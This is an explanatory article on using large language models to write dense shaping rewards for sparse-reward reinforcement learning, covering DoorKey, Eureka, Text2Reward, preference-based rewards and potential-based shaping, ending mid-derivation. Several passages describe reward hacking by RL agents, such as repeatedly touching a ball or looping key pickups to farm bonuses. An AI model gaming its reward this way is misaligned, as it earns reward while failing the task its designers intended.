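# Using large language models to design dense rewards for sparse-reward reinforcement learning, and how the designs are validated

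## Sparse rewards, shaping rewards and the task objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot workshop, and a reward function assigns a number to the outcome of each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. In many tasks the obvious reward function rewards only completion, because completion is easy to check and partial progress is hard to define. Agents learn slowly or not at all from such sparse rewards, so engineers have long added shaping rewards by hand for progress along the way. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write these shaping rewards. An agent can collect more shaping reward without getting better at the task, so anyone who uses shaping rewards also needs a way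 to check them.

### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, or part of it, picks an action, and receives a reward r and a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, π. In the work described here the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability to every available action, and training adjusts the network's parameters, θ. One attempt at the task, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. Training tries to raise the expected return, where the return from step t onward is

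Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of γ with a corridor of five cells in which only entering the last cell gives a reward. With γ = 0, only the final step into that cell has any value. With γ = 1, every move has a value of 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't indicate which way to move. With γ = 0.9, the values rise towards the goal and favour the shortest path. A perfect agent would assign these values, but an agent that has never reached the last cell cannot work them out from its own experience.

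The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero for almost all states and actions. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure sparsity as the share of all possible transitions between states that give a reward above the usual amount, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if that share is above zero but far below one. They set no exact threshold, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing tasks. A dense reward gives informative feedback at many steps of an episode.

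### The DoorKey task

DoorKey, a task in the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement-learning research, is a standard example of a sparse-reward task. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it, and walk to a green goal square. According to Farama's *Door Key* documentation page, the agent sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid and has seven actions, two of which do nothing in this task. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success and 0 for failure. Finishing in a tenth of the allowed steps therefore gives 0.91, and finishing on the last step gives 0.1. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

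Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on the 8×8 version with this reward alone. The agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts after 3,000 episodes and 4.7% after 4,500. On the 5×5 version, a smaller room with the same rules and reward formula, agents trained with the same method succeeded in 99.8% of attempts. On the 8×8 version, agents reached 100% with a reward that human designers had written to include bonuses for intermediate steps. So the agent is capable of the task and the sparse reward describes the goal correctly, but the agent has difficulty learning the task from that reward alone.

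The study, which supplies many of the results in later sections, covers 13 tasks, nine from MiniGrid and four from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. All agents learn with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. The main reward writer is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro serve as checks on two tasks. Most conditions have 10 seeds (runs from different random starting points), although some secondary experiments have fewer. In the main comparison each seed also gets its own generated reward, so the spread between seeds reflects chance differences in both the generated rewards and the training. Success rates are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

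### Why learning stalls before the first success

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient family of algorithms. The simplest member, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then updates the policy like this:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and η is the step size. The return Gₜ scales the update, so actions that came before a large return become more likely, and actions that came before a negative one become less likely. If an episode contains no reward, every Gₜ is zero and so is the update. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) show in *Zero Collapse* that the same holds for a batch of episodes. If all the returns are zero, the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the policy does not change.

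PPO differs slightly because it also trains a critic, a second network V that estimates the expected return from each state. In its simplest form, the critic replaces Gₜ with rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which measures whether a step turned out better than expected. An untrained critic produces arbitrary estimates, so the policy changes even when every reward is zero, but Kumar and colleagues point out that these updates need not move it in a useful direction. Once the critic has learned to predict zero return from every state, the expression is also zero. In a setup like that of Wang and colleagues, only the entropy bonus then remains, a standard term that pushes the policy to keep its actions random.

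When rewards are sparse, the agent has to find its first success by chance. If random behaviour completes a task once in 10,000 episodes, the agent has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one success in 3,000 episodes. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the policy gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser, whatever the current policy. They also argue that the usual remedy, adding random noise to the agent's actions, produces too little variety in the agent's experience. Another remedy is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but this did not solve DoorKey-8×8. Wang and colleagues tried one such method, random network distillation, at three strengths, and the best average was 0.9%.

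Agents can also fail to learn after they first reach the goal. The unshaped DoorKey agents, at 2.3%, succeed too rarely to start learning steadily within the training budget. Agents can also lose a reward they have already found. Kumar and colleagues trained agents to bid in a simulated repeated auction, starting them with bids high enough to win. At one learning rate, all three runs of an algorithm with a critic improved substantially, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there. Updates had pushed the bids below the winning price, so the agents hardly ever saw a winning outcome to learn from. The experiment was small and the task unusual, but the mechanism does not depend on auctions.

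The same obstacle appears when the agent is itself a language model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. All four received no reward during training, and their success rate afterwards was zero. Two of the methods give credit to individual steps by running many continuations from an intermediate point and counting how many succeed. No continuation ever succeeded, so these methods failed even with about five times as much training. All four methods did learn a version of the task that the starting model could already solve about 20% of the time. Dividing the final reward among individual steps therefore does not help an agent that never earns it, and some information about what counts as progress has to come from elsewhere.

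### Paying for progress

A shaping reward provides that information. It is an auxiliary reward added to the task's own reward to guide learning. In DoorKey, a designer might give a small reward for picking up the key and a slightly larger one for opening the door. The agent is far more likely to pick up the key by chance than to complete the whole sequence, so it receives a reward it can learn from much earlier.

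Where rewards occur matters more than how many there are. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze and then blocked some of the unrewarded moves. This made the reward denser by their definition, because a larger share of the remaining moves was rewarded, but agents that explored at random reached the exit less often. Molinghen and Lenaerts attribute the difficulty to unrewarded bottlenecks, which are steps that every route to the goal must include. The door in DoorKey is one example. In a second experiment, several agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit, and adding a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam made learning much faster. When that reward was delayed by one to four steps, longer delays gave worse results, although the reward density stayed the same. Both experiments used small grid worlds, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. They suggest that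 designing a shaping reward requires knowing which steps are necessary and how to detect them promptly.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from a badly chosen shaping reward. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again, without ever trying to win. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that does not serve the task.

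### The reward design problem

Three terms help to describe such failures. The task objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not any number fully captures it. The task score is the number used as a proxy for the objective when measuring performance, such as the success rate. The training reward is the total reward that the agent learns to maximise.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state the design problem formally, following a 2010 definition by Singh and colleagues. It has four ingredients: a model of the world (its states, actions and transitions), a set ℛ of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that takes a reward function and returns a trained policy, and a task score J that assigns a number to any policy. The problem is to find

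f* = argmax J(A(f)), over all f in ℛ

The goal is to choose the reward f so that the policy trained on f gets the highest task score. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition, with J as the expected return under the task's own reward. Ma and colleagues allow any scalar measure and call it fitness.

The formula does not require f to resemble the task score. Training on the task's own reward is one option among many, and it works poorly on DoorKey-8×8. The amount of f the agent collects does not enter the formula either, because J depends only on the resulting policy. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that must find an exit and receives shaping rewards for avoiding obstacles. It could avoid every obstacle but never leave the building, in which case its training reward would look good while its task score stayed at zero.

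How well a reward works also depends on the learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm with different settings. A reward is therefore good for a particular algorithm and amount of training, and a result obtained with PPO may not carry over to another method. Computing J(A(f)) for a single reward takes a full training run, so most of the methods in later sections try to reduce the number or length of those runs.

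The definition assumes that the task score is already settled, which is often not the case. Even DoorKey has two reasonable scores. The success rate counts slow and fast successes equally, while the environment's own reward is higher for fast ones, so someone has to decide whether speed is part of the objective.

### Adding to the task's reward or replacing it

A generated reward can enter training in two ways. In the first, the agent trains on r + F, where r is the task's own reward and F is the generated shaping reward. The DoorKey programs that Wang and colleagues publish do this by adding bonuses to the environment's reward. One early program gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. An agent that does both and then runs out of time receives 0.45 from those two bonuses, whereas the sparse reward alone would have given it nothing.

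In the second way, the generated reward replaces the task's reward. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues give a language model the environment's source code with any existing reward code removed, and the agent trains only on the reward function that the model writes. Eureka evaluates the trained policies by their task score and uses the results to choose among candidate rewards and revise them. One baseline, called Sparse, trains the agent directly on the task score, which is either success or failure on the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks.

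If the language model's reward is added to the task reward, completing the task always earns some reward, but large or repeatable bonuses can outweigh that reward. If it replaces the task reward, completion is rewarded only if the model included a term for it, so an omission can remove the goal from training. Replacement helps when the task score is hard to compute at every step or awkward to optimise, because the designer then needs the score only for evaluation. The best-known theoretical protection applies to addition. It builds the bonus from a potential function (a function that scores states) so that the best policy stays the same. Some studies use both methods. Wang and colleagues add bonuses in MiniGrid but have the model write an alternative to the default reward for two simulated robots that run and hop.

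### From hand shaping to generated code

Hand-designed shaping rewards and their problems long predate language models. Randløv and Alstrøm showed in 1998 that naive bonuses can change which behaviour is best, and Ng and colleagues published the potential-based remedy a year later. Designing rewards remained slow and manual. In a 2023 survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of the reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners polled said that they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said that the results were suboptimal. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 in place of a reward function. The user described the desired behaviour once, and the model then judged the agent's behaviour throughout training. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), the language model instead sets the parameters of a reward, and a separate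 real-time optimiser finds the robot movements that maximise it. The method handled 90% of the tasks its designers set, against 50% for a baseline that had the model combine ready-made skills, but its rewards still relied on components that people had defined in advance. Later in 2023, Eureka and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed that restriction by having GPT-4 write free-form reward code, meaning programs that compute a reward from the simulator's variables. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the field into models that supply reward values themselves and models that write the code to calculate them.

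## Getting a dense reward from a language model

A language model outputs text, but a dense reward is a number at every step. Methods differ in what text they prompt the model for and how they turn it into a number. Some query the model about each situation the agent reaches. Others query it before training for something reusable, such as a program, a list of subgoals or a set of comparisons for training a smaller network. The choice depends mostly on whether the designer has state variables that a program can read, a way to detect subgoals, or only images and text.

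### Scores and comparisons

The simplest approach is to ask the model for the reward itself, as Kwon and colleagues did when they used GPT-3 as a judge. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the model receives the agent's current observation and outputs a number from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for more progress towards the goal. This works even in tasks with no readable state variables. However, it needs a model call for every observation that gets a reward, and nothing ensures that a 3 in one call stands for the same progress as a 3 in another.

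Comparisons remove the need for a consistent scale. The model receives two observations and picks the one that shows more progress, or states no preference. A smaller network, r, then learns to give each observation a number that agrees with these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

If r is 1 higher for o₁ than for o₂, the formula predicts that the language model will choose o₁ about 73% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained network can supply a reward at every step without further calls to the language model.

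*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to NetHack, a large dungeon-exploration game. To encourage exploration, it divided the network's output by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen the same observation in that episode, so a second visit earned an eighth of the first reward. Counting visits is difficult in many other environments, so Klissarov and colleagues later tried to get the same effect from the prompt. They showed the language model pairs of short sequences and steered it away from sequences with repetition. Agents performed about as well as with the counts when the comparisons included the agent's recent behaviour and the reward depended on more than the current observation. Performance collapsed when either condition was missing.

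Another method, which needs less compute, uses an encoder network to convert the observation and a written description of the goal each into a list of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the two lists, so no text has to be generated.

Two other methods evaluate individual actions. In CALM (Pignatelli and colleagues, 2024), the language model breaks the task into subgoals and judges whether each action achieved one. If so, the agent gets an extra reward. In *Latent Reward* (Qu and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes code that rates each step on several factors relevant to the task. A small network then learns to combine the ratings so that the step rewards add up to the episode's return. The network needs episodes with different returns, so it would have little to learn from on DoorKey-8×8, where nearly every early episode returns zero.

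### Templates and plans

With a template, people write the reward terms in advance, and the language model chooses which to use and sets their parameters. *Language to Rewards* prompts the model twice. The model first fills in a form describing the desired motion, for example by choosing whether one object should be close to or far from another. It then converts the completed form into calls to prewritten reward functions.

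Ma and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for Eureka. In one example, the task is for a humanoid robot to run as fast as possible, and the reward consists of three calls that set targets for torso height, speed and heading. The speed term is highest at exactly 3.6, so running faster than that earns no extra reward. The resulting policy scored no better than one trained directly on the task score.

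Templates suit a fixed robot with many similar tasks, because people can check every term once and reuse it. To test how much the format limits the reward, Xie and colleagues took expert-written rewards for six tasks in ManiSkill2, a benchmark for simulated robot manipulation, and removed all the if-else conditions, leaving a plain sum of terms, as in *Language to Rewards*. On three short tasks, such as lifting a cube, the sums worked about as well as code that GPT-4 had written without examples. The sums failed on the three harder tasks. The experts had designed the terms to work with the conditions, so the test may overstate the disadvantage of templates, but it suggests that long tasks need rewards that change from one stage to the next.

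A language model's plan can identify which stages to reward, but the designer must still choose the size of each reward. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for an ordered list of subgoals, which for DoorKey are picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. They use the number of completed subgoals as a potential function and reward the agent based on each change in it.

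Language models often propose plans that cannot work. When Bhambri and colleagues asked for individual moves through small mazes, the models gave incomplete plans that never reached the goal, and rewards based on those plans did not help. They added a verifier, a program that checks each proposed action against the rules of the environment. Suppose the agent has the key and is facing the closed door, and the model proposes moving forward. The verifier rejects the move and adds it to a list of invalid actions in the prompt, and the model tries again. For subgoals, the verifier only has to check that the names are valid and the order is possible. Bhambri and colleagues report that rewards built from these plans substantially reduced the experience that PPO and two other learning algorithms needed.

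The verifier must already contain the relevant rules. On DoorKey, a verifier that can reject opening the door before picking up the key contains most of the plan. The method also assumes a function that detects when the agent has completed each subgoal. It therefore suits tasks whose plans are easy to check but hard to find.

During training, ELLM (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals that make sense in the agent's current situation, instead of following a fixed plan. The agent gets a reward when a description of what it has just done is similar enough to one of the suggestions. This encourages sensible exploration, but the suggestions need not lead to any particular final goal.

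### Comparing the forms

Klissarov and colleagues compared four of these methods: direct scores, preferences, reward code and embedding similarity (the encoder method). The agents trained only on the generated rewards, without the task's own reward. The tests covered four domains:

- MiniWob-Hard, a set of five difficult web tasks
- Wordle, a word-guessing game
- NetHack
- MetaWorld, from which they took three tasks for a simulated robot arm viewed through a camera

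The open model Llama 3 processed text observations, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), processed the camera images. Each result is an average over 10 seeds.

Preferences were the only method that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind on harder, open-ended tasks such as NetHack. Embedding similarity performed worst. Reward code's performance depended heavily on whether the code had meaningful variables to read. Agents trained on preference rewards did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, with average scores of 89.9 and 86.3. For the MetaWorld tasks in that comparison, though, Klissarov and colleagues first fine-tuned PaliGemma on captioned images from the task. Without fine-tuning, its preferences led to only 15% success on one of the three tasks, sweeping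 an object into a hole.

The ranking does not show that preferences are better than code in general. In the text domains, the code prompts gave the model some observations and asked for code that would help make progress, without documenting any variables or functions. A follow-up on MetaWorld varied the model and the information it received:

| Output | Model | Input | Extra information | Success rate |
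|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | GPT-4o | Camera images | None | 0% |
| Reward code | GPT-4o | Camera images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Reward code | Llama 3 70B | State variables | None | 0% |
| Reward code | Llama 3 70B | State variables | Background on available functions | 10% |
| Reward code | GPT-4o | State variables | None | 5% |
| Reward code | GPT-4o | State variables | Background on available functions | 76% |
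| Preferences | PaliGemma | Camera images | None | 72% |

When GPT-4o had the right information, its code matched the preference rewards to within the margin of error, but without that information the code almost never worked. PaliGemma, a much smaller model, did not need that information. Preferences are therefore a good choice when the agent has only images or text, while code suits simulators that already track the relevant facts. Code is also easier to inspect, since a designer can read and change each bonus.

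The same study gives a reason to ask a language model for rewards instead of actions. When GPT-4o chose actions directly, it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks, one of four domains, even though its prompts were more elaborate than those of the reward models. It correctly predicted the observation that would follow an action 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. Recognising progress seems to be easier. In a small grid world like DoorKey, the preference reward highlighted picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned the task in a fraction of the time it needed with the sparse reward.

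A language model still needs information about the rules to recognise progress. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the model's preferences no longer matched good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed the problem.

### What goes into a reward-code prompt

A prompt for reward code describes the task, shows which variables the code can read, and specifies what the function must return. Ma and colleagues use the benchmark's official task description where possible, which is often a single sentence. To show the variables, they use a script that extracts the parts of the environment's source code that define states and actions. This keeps the prompt short and leaves out the simulator's internal workings. If the source code is unavailable, a description of the programming interface can replace it.

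The rest of Eureka's prompt is the same for every task. The reward function may use only variables that exist in the environment. It must return the total reward and a dictionary of its named components, such as a reward for rotating an object and another for keeping the fingers close to it. The names make it possible to track each component during training and use the results in later revisions. The prompt also includes advice to use exponentials to keep components within a fixed range. In one example for a robot hand, the rotation reward is exp(−20d), where d measures how far the object is from its target orientation. This reward is 1 when the object is aligned with the target and falls to about 0.37 at d = 0.05.

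In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues use a shorter description of the environment, written as a set of Python classes with a type and a comment for each attribute. The robot class, for example, includes the gripper's position, how far open it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a function that checks whether it is holding a given object. The types also give the size of each array, such as three numbers for a position. Because classes can refer to one another, the class for movable objects appears only once even if the scene contains several. The format is compact and similar to code that language models have seen in training. However, someone who knows the simulator has to write the description for each environment, whereas Eureka extracts its description automatically.

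The Text2Reward prompt contains more design advice than Eureka's. It lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, and a penalty for large actions. It also suggests dividing the reward into stages with nested if-else statements. In a second version of the prompt, a search program finds the most similar task in a library and adds its reward code as an example.

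The example often improved the structure of the code. In a cube-lifting task, GPT-4 without an example wrote a sum of separate rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting. With an example, it wrote code that rewarded lifting only after the robot had grasped the cube. But an example could also make the code worse. In a door-opening task, the code written with an example left out the term for the door's movement, and the agent learned less well than it did with the code written without one. Agents trained on the generated code learned about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-written rewards in 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, which makes this result more convincing.

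### A reward function for DoorKey

In MiniGrid, Wang and colleagues give the generated function the latest step's observation, action and environment reward, whether the episode has ended, and a dictionary called `info` with facts such as what the agent is carrying. The function also receives a dictionary called `state`, which persists between steps and resets to empty at the start of each episode. The function below simplifies the first program they publish for DoorKey-8×8, keeping the two main bonuses and omitting some smaller terms.

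```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated,
              truncated, info, state):
    total = reward                    # DoorKey's own reward

    # First time the agent holds the key
    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("key"):
        total += 0.2
        state["key"] = True           # do not pay again this episode

    # First time the agent opens the door
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() \
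            and not state.get("door"):
        total += 0.25
        state["door"] = True

    return total, state
```

If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it gets no extra reward, because `state["key"]` is already true. Without the second flag, the agent could open and close the door repeatedly and collect 0.25 each time, so four openings would earn as much as the largest possible reward for completing the task.

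The flags make the reward depend on the episode's history as well as the current observation. The same observation can earn different rewards before the agent first picks up the key and after it has dropped the key again. The difference is harmless here, but it shows why the function needs memory.

The function also depends on details that the language model cannot guess reliably. The field must be called `carrying_type`, its value must be `"key"`, and the event description must contain the words "opened door". If the simulator used different wording, the function would never give the second bonus, and Python would report no error.

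### Running the code before training

Wang and colleagues run each new function in a sandbox, a restricted environment that permits only basic operations such as `min`, `max`, `len` and mathematical functions. They first call the function on dummy inputs. If it has a syntax error or crashes, they return the error message to the language model and allow up to three retries.

Xie and colleagues also return error messages to the model and repeat this until the code runs, which reduced the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. To see what goes wrong without such feedback, they examined 100 programs written without examples and 100 written with them. Of the programs written without examples, 13 had errors. Six used an attribute that belonged to a different class, three used an attribute that did not exist, three had syntax errors or arrays of the wrong shape, and one used the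 wrong function from a software package. Of those written with examples, 10 had errors, in similar proportions. Most of the errors in both groups came from misusing the environment's interface.

Eureka deals with faulty code mainly by requesting many programs at once. In every environment Ma and colleagues tested, at least one of the first 16 programs ran. If each program fails independently with probability p, the chance that all 16 fail is p¹⁶, which is about 1 in 65,000 at p = 0.5 but 19% at p = 0.9. Requesting more programs can therefore compensate for occasional errors, but a confusing interface description that makes nearly every program fail is still a problem.

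Newer models differ in how well they follow the required format. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the sandbox accepted all 80 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and all 76 from Claude Opus 5 without a retry. DeepSeek V4 Pro also produced 80 acceptable programs, but the sandbox rejected 29 other attempts. The checker could not extract a function from 14 of these, 11 tried to import a forbidden module, and the other four returned the wrong kind of output or used an undefined name. These faults are weak evidence about the quality of the reward design.

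Failures can also distort results if researchers leave them out. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, only five of 10 runs finished on one robot task and four of 10 on another because of invalid programs. An average over the finished runs shows how well the method works when it produces valid code, which may be better than a user should expect.

Passing these checks shows only that the code ran on the inputs provided. Dummy inputs may never trigger the branch for opening the door, so an error there could go unnoticed until training. A function that always returns zero would also pass.

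### How much the interface description matters

Wang and colleagues used two prompts for MiniGrid. The basic prompt contains a short summary of the interface. Some programs generated from it used `info` fields that did not exist, and some misread the action numbers, for example by treating "turn left" as a movement to the left. The complete prompt defines all seven actions, explains the numbers in the observation grid and lists every available field. With this prompt, an automatic code check found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in the initial or final programs from any of the three models. The check can miss a valid action number used with the wrong meaning.

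On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate of agents trained with Haiku's first program also rose, from 58.3% with the basic prompt to 79.2% with the complete one. On KeyCorridor, a harder MiniGrid task in which the agent has to find a key and use it to reach an object behind a locked door, the rate rose from 31.2% to 52.1%. The interface description may not explain the whole improvement, because the complete prompt also includes advice such as using one-time bonuses. Each of the four results also comes from 10 seeds and has a standard deviation of more than 35 points. Haiku's programs still led to success only about half the time on KeyCorridor after the interface errors had disappeared, so correct code can still contain a poor reward.

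Giving the language model more information can make its reward less effective. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed `event_text`, the field that describes events in words, from both the prompt and the running environment. The language model could revise its reward up to three times with or without this field. On DoorKey-8×8, removing it lowered average success from 96.6% to 94.4%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The reward programs could still detect the key pickup from the field that shows what the agent is carrying. On KeyCorridor, average success rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. After examining the programs, Wang and colleagues suggest that event descriptions encouraged overly specific rules, while programs without them relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying.

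The KeyCorridor result is weak evidence for that explanation. Each condition had only five seeds, and the language model wrote new programs for each, so the comparison includes chance differences between programs. In the main experiment, the same method with event descriptions reached 86.7% over 10 seeds. Two runs of the same setup therefore differed by 31.5 points, which is almost exactly the apparent benefit of removing the field.

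## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward program can run without errors and still give the most reward to the wrong behaviour. The flags in the DoorKey function prevent one such mistake, rewarding the agent repeatedly for the same key. A more general protection is to penalise the agent whenever it loses progress that it was rewarded for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the penalty must be for the bonus to leave the best policy unchanged. Their result, potential-based shaping, holds for any measure of progress, including a bad one from a language model. It does not guarantee that the agent will learn faster, or that it will find the best policy before training ends.

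### The derivation

The designer chooses a potential function Φ that gives each state a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same γ as in the return. A direct reward would pay the agent Φ at every step for being in a good state. The potential form instead pays for an improvement in Φ, a contrast that *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates for robot control.

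Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If G is the return under the task's own reward, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Setting the potential of the final state to zero makes the shaped return G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount. If one policy beats another by 0.3 under the task's reward, the gap is still 0.3 after shaping.

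The same holds from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) notes when stating the theorem. Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, an added reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. In DoorKey, for example, the designer knows that every solution needs the key, so a one-time bonus for it does little harm. In a building with a second, unlocked route, the same bonus could make a detour for the key optimal.

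### Picking up and dropping the key

Suppose Φ is 0.5 while the DoorKey agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Dropping it on the next step gives 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is discounted to −0.495 because it comes one step later. The total discounted bonus for picking up and dropping the key is therefore exactly zero.

A plain bonus of 0.2 for each pick-up rewards the agent on every loop. An agent that repeats the loop for 640 steps, the episode limit on DoorKey-8×8, collects a discounted total of about 10, whereas completing the task earns less than 1.

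The potential deducts 0.005 for each step the agent holds the key, because 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005. The agent gains nothing by dropping the key and picking it up again, since the discounted total is −0.00995, the same as for holding the key for two steps. When the agent reaches the goal, the potential returns to zero and the last step deducts 0.5. After discounting, the initial 0.495, the per-step deductions and the final deduction cancel, so a successful agent keeps exactly the return that the task's own reward gives it.

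### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) being zero. Otherwise the shaped return depends on where the agent finishes, and therefore on its policy, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out. For example, in a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode and Φ depends only on distance to the goal, a lava square beside the goal might have a potential of 0.8. An agent that steps into it after ten moves then keeps a bonus of about 0.72 despite failing. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state removes this incentive. A network that learns Φ from data may not output zero there, so the program has to set it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

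Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. This is right if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as the end of the task. But some implementations treat it as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. An accurate estimate already includes −Φ(s_N), so the potential should then keep its ordinary value.

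Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the task's own reward remains in the total. If an agent trains on F alone, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀). The guarantee therefore does not apply to a method like Eureka, in which the generated reward replaces the task's reward. Shaping also does not correct faults in the task's reward, so if an agent can earn the sparse reward without achieving the task objective, it still can after shaping.

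Later work relaxed the requirement that Φ be a fixed function of the current state. Φ can change during training, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) proved in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that it can depend on the episode's history if the leftover terms do not depend on the agent's current action. Dependence on history matters for generated code that uses flags to record earlier events in the episode.

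### Why learning can still be slow

The theorem does not help a designer choose Φ. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function, which is the return a perfect agent would expect from each state. With this potential, every best action earns a total reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. However, a designer who knew this function would already have solved the task.

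Even this ideal potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used it in a 25×25 grid with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q for every state and action. When all the estimates started at zero, the agent learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looked better than the best one, so the agent had to try them all. At −1, almost any action looked good after one try, so the agent tended to repeat whatever it had tried first.

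The size of Φ also affects learning. Müller and Kudenko show that when value estimates start at zero, the potential should stay between the ordinary step reward and the goal reward. The key example breaks this rule when the agent finishes late. In DoorKey, the reward for success on the last allowed step is only 0.1, and subtracting the potential makes it −0.4. Finishing is still the best policy, but after a late first success, an agent could estimate that finishing is worse than not finishing.

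Discounting can also give small improvements a negative bonus. At Φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a robot that raises its potential to 0.504 receives 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5, or about −0.001. The bonus is positive only if the potential rises by more than about 0.005. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts all the ordinary step rewards by the same amount. But this also creates a large reward or penalty on entering any terminal state, so the agent may rush to end the episode or avoid ending it.

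*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that, with zero terminal potential, all episodes that miss the goal have the same shaped return from the start, because the shaping terms telescope. In REINFORCE, the return from step t of a failed episode is −Φ(sₜ), whatever action the agent took. Its contribution to the update averages to zero over the policy's actions. Before the first success, the potential can therefore guide REINFORCE no better than the sparse reward does.

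Algorithms with a critic can benefit, but only for a while. An untrained critic that predicts roughly zero everywhere leaves F visible at each step, so the policy moves towards states with higher potential. If the agent keeps failing, the critic eventually learns to predict −Φ(s), and the step-by-step signal becomes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s) = 0

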